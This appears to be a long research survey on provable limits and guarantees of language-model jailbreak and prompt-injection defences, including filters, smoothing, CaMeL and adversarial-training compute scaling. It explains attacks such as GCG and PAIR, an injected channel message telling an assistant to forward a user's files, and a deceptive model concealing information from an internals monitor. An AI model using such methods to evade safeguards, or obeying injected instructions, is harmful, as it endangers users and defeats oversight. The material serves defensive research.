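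The proof starts with a point $z$ that isn't safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Such a point must exist because the space is connected. The nearby safe prompts all score below $\tau$, so by continuity $f(z)$ is at most $\tau$. Since $z$ isn't safe, $f(z)$ must equal $\tau$. $D$ leaves safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves $z$ unchanged. The score of $z$ after the defence is therefore still $\tau$, so the defence is not complete.

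Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the score is $f(x)=x$ and the threshold is 0.5. The defence $D$ must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity $D(0.5)=0.5$. The defence can make every prompt above 0.5 safe by using $D(x)=1-x$ there, which maps 0.8 to 0.2, for example. The only failure is the prompt at 0.5, whose score stays exactly at the threshold.

A slightly more cautious defence avoids even this failure. Let $D(x)$ be $x$ up to 0.4 and 0.4 above that. This function is continuous and complete, but it changes the safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove more generally that if the defence may change the scores of safe prompts by up to $\varepsilon$, some borderline prompt still has a score of at least $\tau-\varepsilon$ after the defence. This bound allows the score to be below the threshold.

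Developers can also choose the threshold so that borderline behaviour does no damage. *The Engineering Prescription*, a companion page to the paper, recommends making the model's behaviour at the threshold a polite refusal, and calls the theorem in that case "mathematically true but operationally uninteresting".

### When some prompts stay unsafe

A stronger theorem concludes that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but it needs a condition on steepness. Suppose $D$ never stretches the distance between two prompts by more than a factor of $K$. Since $D$ leaves $z$ where it is, a prompt at distance $\delta$ from $z$ ends up within $K\delta$ of $z$, so it has moved by at most $(K+1)\delta$. Let $\ell$ be the most that the defence changes the score per unit of distance moved. Then the prompt stays unsafe if

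$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)\,\delta$$

Bhatt and colleagues estimated that Llama-3-8B's score rises by about 5 per unit where it crosses the threshold most steeply, and they assumed a hypothetical defence with $\ell$ and $K$ of about 1. A prompt 0.1 units from $z$ in the steep direction would then have a score of about $\tau+0.5$. The defence could lower it by at most 0.2, so the prompt would stay unsafe. In the folded-line example, $\ell$ and $K$ are also 1, but the score rises by only 1 per unit, which is less than the 2 required.

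The condition depends on the defence as well as the model. If a defence moves prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest, $\ell$ can be as large as the steepest slope anywhere, and then no prompt meets the condition. The theorem applies mainly to defences that move prompts in directions that barely lower the score.

The experiments in the paper illustrate this. Bhatt and colleagues scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an obsolete model, and placed them on a two-dimensional grid according to how indirect each request was and how much it appealed to authority. Of 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. They first used a "defence" that changed nothing. The theorem correctly predicted that all 66 cells would stay unsafe, but this didn't test it, because unchanged prompts keep their scores. They then designed a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the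 score fell fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, but 65 others were also unsafe after the defence was applied.

They also tried defences that moved each unsafe cell towards safety by a limited number of grid steps. The number of cells left unsafe was 55 with a limit of one step, 29 with three steps, 3 with five steps and 0 with eight steps. These defences jump between cells, so the theorem for continuous defences doesn't apply to them. The tests are weak evidence about real defences because they only moved points on the map of scores and never rewrote an actual prompt. But they do show that a discontinuous defence can succeed where the theorem rules out a continuous one.

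### What the computer check establishes

Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The current version of the Lean proof has 46 files and about 360 theorems, with no unproved steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This shows that the checked conclusions follow from their assumptions. Lean can't check whether real prompts form a connected space, whether a real defence is continuous, or whether $f$ measures harm.

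Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is useful. An earlier version of the stronger theorem, still in the files, used the steepest slope of $f$ anywhere in place of $\ell$. No score can rise faster than its steepest slope, so no prompt can meet the condition. Lean accepted the proof because a theorem that applies to no prompts is vacuously true.

*Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, the page that hosts the Lean files, summarises the main result as covering any mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged prompts from being exactly the safe set. Stated this broadly, the assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because if the two sets differ, a defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave some prompt outside the safe set unchanged.

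### Prompts made of tokens, and filters that refuse

Text is discrete, so real prompts do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that scores for any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem holds. That is correct, but the borderline point might then lie between two real prompts and not correspond to any text.

A version of the theorem also holds for finite sets. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and never turns two different prompts into the same one, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe. This is because each safe prompt already maps to itself, so turning an unsafe prompt into a safe one would give two prompts the same output. But a defence doesn't need to keep unsafe prompts distinct. If it can recognise which prompts are unsafe, it can replace them all with one harmless message and leave every safe prompt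 unchanged. The model then can't tell what the original request was, so any record of attacks has to be made before the prompts are replaced.

Most filters reject some prompts and leave the rest unchanged. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another companion page, excludes systems that can reject a prompt, along with blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, safety training and human review. This seems to conflict with the paper's introduction, which gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences it addresses.

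Within their scope, the theorems extend to some more complicated systems. In a conversation, a borderline prompt exists at every turn. If the defence is randomised, some prompt has an *average* score of exactly $\tau$, under a similar continuity assumption. Chains of tools can make the problem worse, because each tool may increase the differences between inputs. Five tools that each double a difference would multiply it by 32.

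### Adversarial prompts that nobody can list

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can cover every adversarial prompt. There are infinitely many such prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. That alone proves little, because a short rule can cover an infinite set. For example, checking the last digit is enough to identify every even number.

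The main argument adapts a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of one letter have low complexity, while a million random letters almost certainly have high complexity. Chaitin proved that for any proof checker, there is a limit $n$ such that the checker cannot confirm that any particular text has complexity greater than $n$, even though nearly all long texts do.

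Suppose a checker could confirm that a text has a complexity greater than $n$, however large $n$ is. A program could then search all texts and all possible proofs, and print the first text that the checker confirms to be that complex. The program consists of a fixed part and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. It would print a text that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

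Vassilev applies this to adversarial prompts and concludes that some of them will evade any policy. That doesn't follow, because the theorem limits what a checker can prove about a prompt's *complexity*, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. For example, a one-line program can enforce without error a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "poison". No prompt evades this policy, even though the theorem still applies to it: the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, and for many of them no checker can prove how complex they are.

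Another problem is that the version for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length, allows for the possibility that short programs can print every blocked prompt. In that case, the claim about complexity is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as satisfying the theorem, even though no checker should be able to prove a false claim.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. The proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt, so defenders can still gain by searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

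*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) has a sounder result of this kind. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output violates it. For a model that can produce any text, a filter that blocks all violations and nothing else exists if and only if the policy is decidable. For example, a ban on programs that contain a certain command is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. A filter can still prevent every violation of an undecidable policy, but it must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Users may hardly ever need the permitted outputs it blocks.

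### Worst cases and ordinary risk

These theorems give little information about how often a defence fails. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof can produce adversarial prompts quickly, but only for the model in that proof. Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Vassilev estimates how much time an attacker would need to find a prompt that works on a real model. Wolf and colleagues do estimate how long such a prompt has to be, using their Behavior Expectation Bounds.

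Tests can also miss a failure that is much more common in real use than in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, which appears in one test prompt in a million but one real prompt in a thousand. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of encountering the trigger, while a million real prompts would contain it about 1,000 times. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses this situation and concludes that testing a model only from the outside can't guarantee safety in the worst case. It notes that its proofs concern worst-case constructions, whereas practical defences exploit the structure of particular attacks. It recommends combining tests with safeguards in training, monitoring in use and access to the model's internals.

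A monitor with access to the model's internals could get around the gap in computing power by letting the model decode a disguised request and then reading the result from its hidden state. Ordinary models do carry usable information about harm in their hidden states. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters need access to the weights, but that access might not be enough, because a model built to deceive might conceal this information from the monitor.

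Measured failure rates depend on details that no impossibility theorem describes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that act on prompts against attacks that change a request's wording or framing. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. Most of the risk was in two models, Phi-4 and Granite, while four others largely resisted. Depending on the defence, the success rate ranged from 20.0% to 38.0% for Phi-4 and from 28.0% to 62.5% for Granite. No defence was best for both, and every single-turn defence made at least one model less safe. Choosing a different model would have reduced the risk more reliably than adding one of these defences, but none of the theorems distinguishes the resistant models from the vulnerable ones.

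None of these theorems rules out a certificate, a partial defence that proves no change of a stated kind can alter a particular output.

| Theorem | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters and time-lock puzzles | A filter that works on every possible model while doing far less computation than the model | Filters for particular models, filters about as powerful as the model, and defences that use the model's internals |
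| Output filters and time-lock puzzles | An efficient filter that detects every kind of harm, however that harm is defined | Filters for harm that is recognisable in the answer |
| Defense trilemma | A continuous rewriting of prompts that leaves all safe ones unchanged and puts every score strictly below the threshold | Refusals, discontinuous filters, changes to some safe prompts, and a threshold at which behaviour is harmless |
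| Defense trilemma with the steepness condition | A continuous rewriting that makes every prompt safe although the score rises faster than the rewriting can lower it | Rewriting that lowers the score fast enough, and everything outside the basic trilemma |
| Unprovable complexity | A checker that can prove how complex every blocked prompt is | A filter that blocks every harmful prompt |
| Undecidable policies | A filter that blocks every violation and nothing else | Exact filters for decidable policies, and filters that also block some permitted outputs |

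## Which guarantees of robustness can be proved today?

Researchers can already prove that some uses of language models are robust, but only against small edits. Other guarantees come from restricting what the software around the model can do, which leaves the model itself as easy to fool as before. Both kinds of guarantee hold only under a *threat model*, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can change and which parts of the system the defender can trust.

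### Erasing what an attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that uses a filter to label prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest threat model, the attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The procedure runs the filter on the whole input and on each version with the last 1 to $d$ tokens removed. If the filter flags any of these inputs, the procedure labels the original input harmful.

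To see why the guarantee holds, suppose $d$ is 20 and the attacker added 13 tokens. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests lacks exactly those 13 tokens, so it is the original harmful prompt. If the filter recognises that prompt, the attack fails, whatever the 13 tokens were. Erase-and-check therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the filter catches the same harmful prompts without the added tokens.

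Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the guarantee without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee was 92% on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts. Those 120 came from the same collection as the training prompts, so this filter may do worse on harmful requests in another style.

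A larger $d$ doesn't lower these figures, but it requires more checks. The number also depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, the counts are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About $7\times10^{20}$ |

In the last case, the procedure has to try every way of removing up to 20 of the 100 tokens:

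$$\sum_{i=0}^{20}\binom{100}{i}$$

At a million checks per second, this would take about 22 million years. Kumar and colleagues tested at most 6 scattered tokens, and checking each prompt with DistilBERT then took about 28 seconds. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way.

Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm for 2% of harmless prompts, and 1,811 checks for 84%. Real errors are not independent, because the checked versions of a prompt overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT to accept harmless prompts with pieces missing, and it still labelled 98.3% of harmless prompts correctly when the procedure removed blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and they tested it only with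 blocks of up to 12 tokens.

The guarantee holds only if the input contains the whole original prompt, so it doesn't apply if the attacker replaces even one of the prompt's words.

### Averaging over random changes

Randomised smoothing can cover replaced words. The defender makes many randomly altered copies $z$ of a prompt $x$, runs a detector $f$ on each copy and uses the average score:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)]$$

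Suppose the defender hides each token with probability $\beta$, and the attacker has replaced $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the copy looks just like a copy of the original prompt. The attack can only change the detector's score on the other copies. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the resulting bound:

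$$g(x_{\text{adv}})\ge g(x)-(1-\beta^d)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a detector that flags every copy of the original, replacing two tokens could lower the average from 1 to 0.01, and replacing four could lower it to 0.0001. The defender therefore has to treat a prompt as harmful even when very few copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. At that threshold the bound can cover at most four replaced tokens, and at a threshold of 0.5 it covers none. Hiding more tokens would strengthen the bound but also hide the words the detector needs.

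The *certified radius* is the largest number of replaced tokens that the guarantee covers. On 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, the average radius for a detector built on GPT-4o was 2.02 tokens, using a version of the method that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. For Llama-3-8B it was 1.54. Another test kept the first ten tokens of each prompt fixed, added padding at the end and allowed changes only after the fixed part. The average radius for Llama-3-8B in that test was 6.41.

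These small guarantees take a lot of computation, since each one required a million altered copies of the prompt. They don't cover inserted or deleted tokens. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at ordinary prompts but didn't independently measure how often it would flag harmless ones. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 for some of the detectors, the average radius fell to zero.

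Randomised defences did much better in tests against attacks than their certificates guarantee. Models still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests under the strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the defence and added 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues don't believe the defences are that robust. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and that randomness can make a successful attack hard to find even though it still exists. The true worst case lies somewhere between the certificate and the measured result.

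### Inserted and deleted tokens

Random deletion extends smoothing to texts of different lengths, because two texts that differ by a few insertions or deletions can become identical after enough tokens are deleted. *RS-Del* (2023) used this to certify classifiers against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a certain number of edits, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the share of deleted tokens to the length of the text, since a classifier can usually lose a larger share of a long text and still classify it correctly.

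They report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more replaced tokens, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million. These methods also certify only classifiers, such as those that label news topics, and not the free text that a chatbot writes.

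Some published certificates may not be valid at all. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a random subset of a prompt's tokens, classify many such subsets and take a majority vote. Their condition for a certificate is

$$p_A-p_B>1-2P_0$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the leading and second label and $P_0$ is the probability that a subset contains none of the attacker's tokens. Suppose each subset keeps 40% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one, so $P_0$ is 0.6. The right side is then −0.2, and a vote of 55% to 45% passes. But the replaced token appears in 40% of the subsets, and if all of these had voted for the leading label, changing their votes would cut its share to 15%. The right side should be $2(1-P_0)$, which is 0.8 here. The defence may still work in practice, and Cheng and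 colleagues report that it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies random changes to a chatbot's prompt instead of a classifier's input. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy and collects the chatbot's replies. A judge marks each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority verdict.

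If each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the whole defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and ten copies, this is 99.4%. To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the text added by the attacker is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the added characters have changed. In their tests on Llama 2, attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them added by the attacker. Changing 10% of the characters in such a prompt would alter about nine of the added ones, so if $k$ were 5, $\alpha$ would be about 0.99.

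This assumption is about the attack rather than the model, so an attacker can make it false by finding text that still works after many changes. Ordinary prose is likely to work, because language models can usually understand text with typing errors. In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds optimised gibberish, to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewords the whole request. They also tried an attack designed against a stand-in for SmoothLLM, which worked no better than the ordinary one.

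Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small open models and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attacks became less successful, but their success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. For gibberish attacks on Llama 2, they fitted this curve, where $k$ is the number of changed characters:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

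According to this curve, about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow a small probability $\varepsilon$ that an attack survives $k$ or more changes. With $k=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, they calculate that ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of stopping such an attack. Allowing for such attacks is more realistic, but they estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, so the result is a prediction about similar attacks rather than a worst-case guarantee.

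All of these guarantees weaken over the course of a conversation. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.95 on each turn, the guarantee falls to 0.60 over ten turns and 0.36 over twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, obtain better figures by assuming that a conversation well away from unsafe territory will probably stay away from it on the next turn. If this holds with a probability of 0.98 on each turn, the guarantee over ten turns is 0.82. The assumption must hold for every safe state and every permitted attack, but Liu and colleagues estimated the probability from samples. Their formal guarantee also covers only small edits, such as a few changed characters per message, not attacks that gradually change the subject.

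### Instructions and data in one stream

A different kind of guarantee concerns prompt injection. When an assistant summarises a web page, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens can mark where the page begins and ends, but the model learns what they mean only from training. The network processes a command in the page in the same way as a command from the user, so nothing in its design stops the model from following both.

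*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that other areas of computer science explicitly separate instructions from data, and proposes a way to measure how well a language model does so. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the network's architecture, describes the test as using 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. For each pair, the tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instruction or the data, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it is in the instruction and ignores it when it is in the data.

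The measure can be used to compare models, but a high score doesn't guarantee robustness, because the score is an average over a fixed set of probes and an attacker can search for text that the model fails to ignore.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, a system that remains useful even if injected text completely fools the model that reads it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step of the task. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It cannot call tools and can only return values that the program requires, such as a name or an address. The interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the steps and calls the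 tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The first model writes a program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. An attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the assistant to forward the user's files. The second model may try to obey, but the program has no step that forwards files, and the second model can't add one.

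The attacker can still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the message would then go there. To prevent this, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that allows or denies the call. A policy could forbid sending messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. However, it would also block the message when the address in the channel was Bob's, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from but cannot check whether it is right.

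CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as that the assistant must eventually close every ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the entire program before it runs. They turn the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and use a *model checker*, a tool that searches such diagrams for violations of a logical formula. One of their policies is

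$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. The check allows for any number of loop repetitions because it doesn't work out how many will occur. This avoids missing a violation but can reject a safe program.

These guarantees hold only if the interpreter and policies are correct and the trusted sources are trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is a poor basis for strong guarantees about information flow, because features such as exceptions make programs hard to analyse in advance.

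CaMeL also leaves some things unprotected by design. It treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks. An injected instruction can make a summary false, and a policy on tool calls won't detect this if the summary goes only to the user. Some tasks don't fit the design, such as a user's request to do whatever an email says. The first model can't write the program without knowing what is in the email, and letting it read the email would remove the protection.

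### What counts as the same meaning, or as harm?

The certificates for edits don't cover paraphrase, which usually changes far more than two or six tokens. A radius large enough to cover paraphrase would also include texts with a different meaning. For example, replacing "poison" with "feed" in a question about a neighbour's dog makes the question harmless.

Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an editor could replace in each harmful prompt without any risk of removing its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, barely more than the certified radius of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector. A detector with a much larger radius on these prompts would have to flag some harmless requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may need to measure distance by meaning instead of tokens.

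Nobody has a usable measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. A proof that a model is robust to paraphrase would need a precise specification of every text that means the same as the original. A list of synonyms covers replaced words but not rearranged sentences, and many synonyms work only in some contexts. A certificate based on another model's similarity score would fail on any text that the other model scores wrongly, and an attacker could look for such texts. A long series of very small rewordings can gradually turn one request into another, so a proof can't simply assume that each one preserves meaning.

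Harm is no easier to define. Robey and colleagues assume that a function can classify replies as objectionable or not, and admit that this is difficult and often subjective. In practice, the function may be a search for a fixed phrase, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Some of these judges counted a reply as a jailbreak when the chatbot had only said that the question contained unrelated words. Erase-and-check depends on its filter in the same way. It guarantees that an attacker can't hide a prompt the filter would flag, whether or not the filter classifies that prompt correctly.

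Whether a text is harmful also depends on facts that aren't in it, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A table of lethal doses is useful to a pharmacist and to a poisoner. CaMeL avoids part of this problem because its policies refer to things a program can record, such as where an address came from. But someone still has to write those policies, and a payment can do harm even if the recipient and the amount came from trusted sources.

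## Do defences keep pace as models and attackers use more computing power?

Proofs of robustness cover small edits to the input, or the actions of the software around a model. To make the model itself harder to fool, developers commonly use adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it to respond correctly. This method has no proof of robustness, and its effectiveness depends on how much computing power the defender uses to find attacks and how much an attacker uses later.

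### The search inside adversarial training

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the aim of adversarial training as

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal T} L\big(f(t(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with the right answer $y$, $L$ is the size of the error, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of changes that keep the right answer the same. As in Zhang and colleagues' formula for robustness, the maximum selects the most damaging change and the minimum selects the model that does best under it.

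The inner search takes a lot of computation because the most damaging change to the input depends on the model's current weights, so the defender must keep searching as training changes them. Text makes the search harder, since 20 added tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow more than $10^{100}$ combinations. GCG, the attack that adds optimised gibberish, uses gradients to pick promising replacements and then tests many of them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts one GCG step as equivalent in computation to about 131 runs of the model. On that count, a 64-step search takes the equivalent of about 8,400 runs, while training once on the text it finds takes the equivalent of about three.

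For a chatbot, the right response to an attack is usually a refusal. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, use the standard objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x+s)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{good answer}\mid u)\big]$$

The first term rewards refusing a harmful request $x$ with the attacker's text $s$ added, and the second rewards answering an ordinary request $u$ well. The search chooses $s$ to make one particular harmful answer as probable as possible. This is not quite the same as making a refusal improbable, so the search can miss text that leads to a different harmful answer.

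A more basic problem, according to Zaremba and colleagues, is that nobody can list $\mathcal T$ in advance. Developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers then look for others.

Another method uses less compute by perturbing the embeddings, or the hidden states in a later layer, instead of the words. These are continuous numbers, so the defender can move all of them at once in the direction that increases the error, without testing candidate words one by one. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. However, the model may learn to resist inputs that no user could type, and the defender has to limit the size of the perturbation. When Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker set several embeddings without limit, the attack succeeded almost every time.

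### Training on short attacks

Longer adversarial texts tend to make stronger attacks, but they also take longer to find. Fu and colleagues argue that defenders can train on short ones. Their theory is about a much simpler system, a single layer of attention without the usual non-linear step. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved example. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and may shift each one by a limited distance. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the average error under attack is at most

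$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each example. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. If attacks become four times as long, $M_{\text{test}}^2$ grows by a factor of 16. Doubling the training length increases $M_{\text{train}}^4$ by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. The training length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

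The bound is loose, however. A model that always predicted zero would have an average error of half the total variance of an example, whatever the attacker did. The full bound is always more than four times that, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained model does better than always predicting zero. Fu and colleagues also analysed a simpler training loss that is an upper limit on the true one, and assumed that the attacker's addition is not much longer than the original prompt.

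Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG attacks that added 5 to 50 tokens, then tested them against attacks that added up to 120. For GCG, the attack success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at more than 0.7 in every model. The results were mixed for attacks absent from training. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST, another method that adds tokens, and zero for a third method. Two other attacks rarely succeeded after training, so their success rates varied too little to show much correlation. Even the high correlations are weak evidence for the square root in particular, because a success rate that rises with the attack's length and falls with the training length would also correlate with the plain ratio of the two.

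The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact formula. Training with 20 added tokens lowered the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. Training with more added tokens didn't help against PAIR, which rewords the whole request. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20 tokens, but was 55% after training with 50.

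### Both sides on the same scale

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, directly compared the computing power of attackers and defenders. They used ten Pythia research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most experiments they turned each model into a classifier with two labels. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. A seventh task tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

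Howe and colleagues attacked the models with RandomToken, GCG and BEAST. They measured the share of inputs that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it, so that a lack of ability would not count as a lack of robustness. Using classifiers also let them compare models of very different sizes, since even the smallest did well on most of the tasks.

Increasing a model's size did not, by itself, reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. They also refused harmful requests more reliably under attack,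 but the versions in that test had already had safety training.

More computing helped attackers steadily. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computing spent, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^b\kappa^a$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between models and tasks. With $a=0.5$, for instance, a hundredfold increase in computing would multiply the odds of success by ten, and take an attack from a success rate of 1% to about 9%.

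Howe and colleagues trained models adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to become equally robust. But each round takes so much more computing on a larger model that the larger models used more in total.

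The protection carried over from the GCG attack to the BEAST attack, but it depended on where the attacker added tokens. After training on tokens added at the end of the text, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection when the tokens came 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

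### What the slope means

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing an attacker needs for a success rate of 2% after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A=c\,D^{s}$$

$A$ is the computing that the attack needs, $D$ is the computing used for adversarial training, $s$ is the slope and $c$ sets the height of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defender's computing would force the attacker to double theirs. Every measured slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses 100 times as much computing, the attacker needs only $100^{0.5}=10$ times as much to keep the same success rate. To make the attacker need 100 times as much, the defender has to use 10,000 times as much.

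A slope below 1 describes how the computing power needed by each side grows, not which side uses more. Howe and colleagues count the attacker's computing power for a single input and the defender's for the whole training. The defender trains the model once to protect against all attackers, while an attacker who optimises each text separately must repeat the computation for every new one.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, because the lines for larger models were higher. Suppose a small model has $c=1$ and a slope of 0.5, so that an attack takes 100 units of compute when the defender uses 10,000 on training. If the defender then uses 1,000,000 units to train a larger model with the same slope but $c=4$, an attack takes 4,000. The defender's compute rises by a factor of 100 and the attacker's by 40, compared with 10 if the model had stayed the same size. If the larger model's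 $c$ were above 10, the attacker's compute would rise by a larger factor than the defender's. Howe and colleagues suggest that this could happen if the trend continues.

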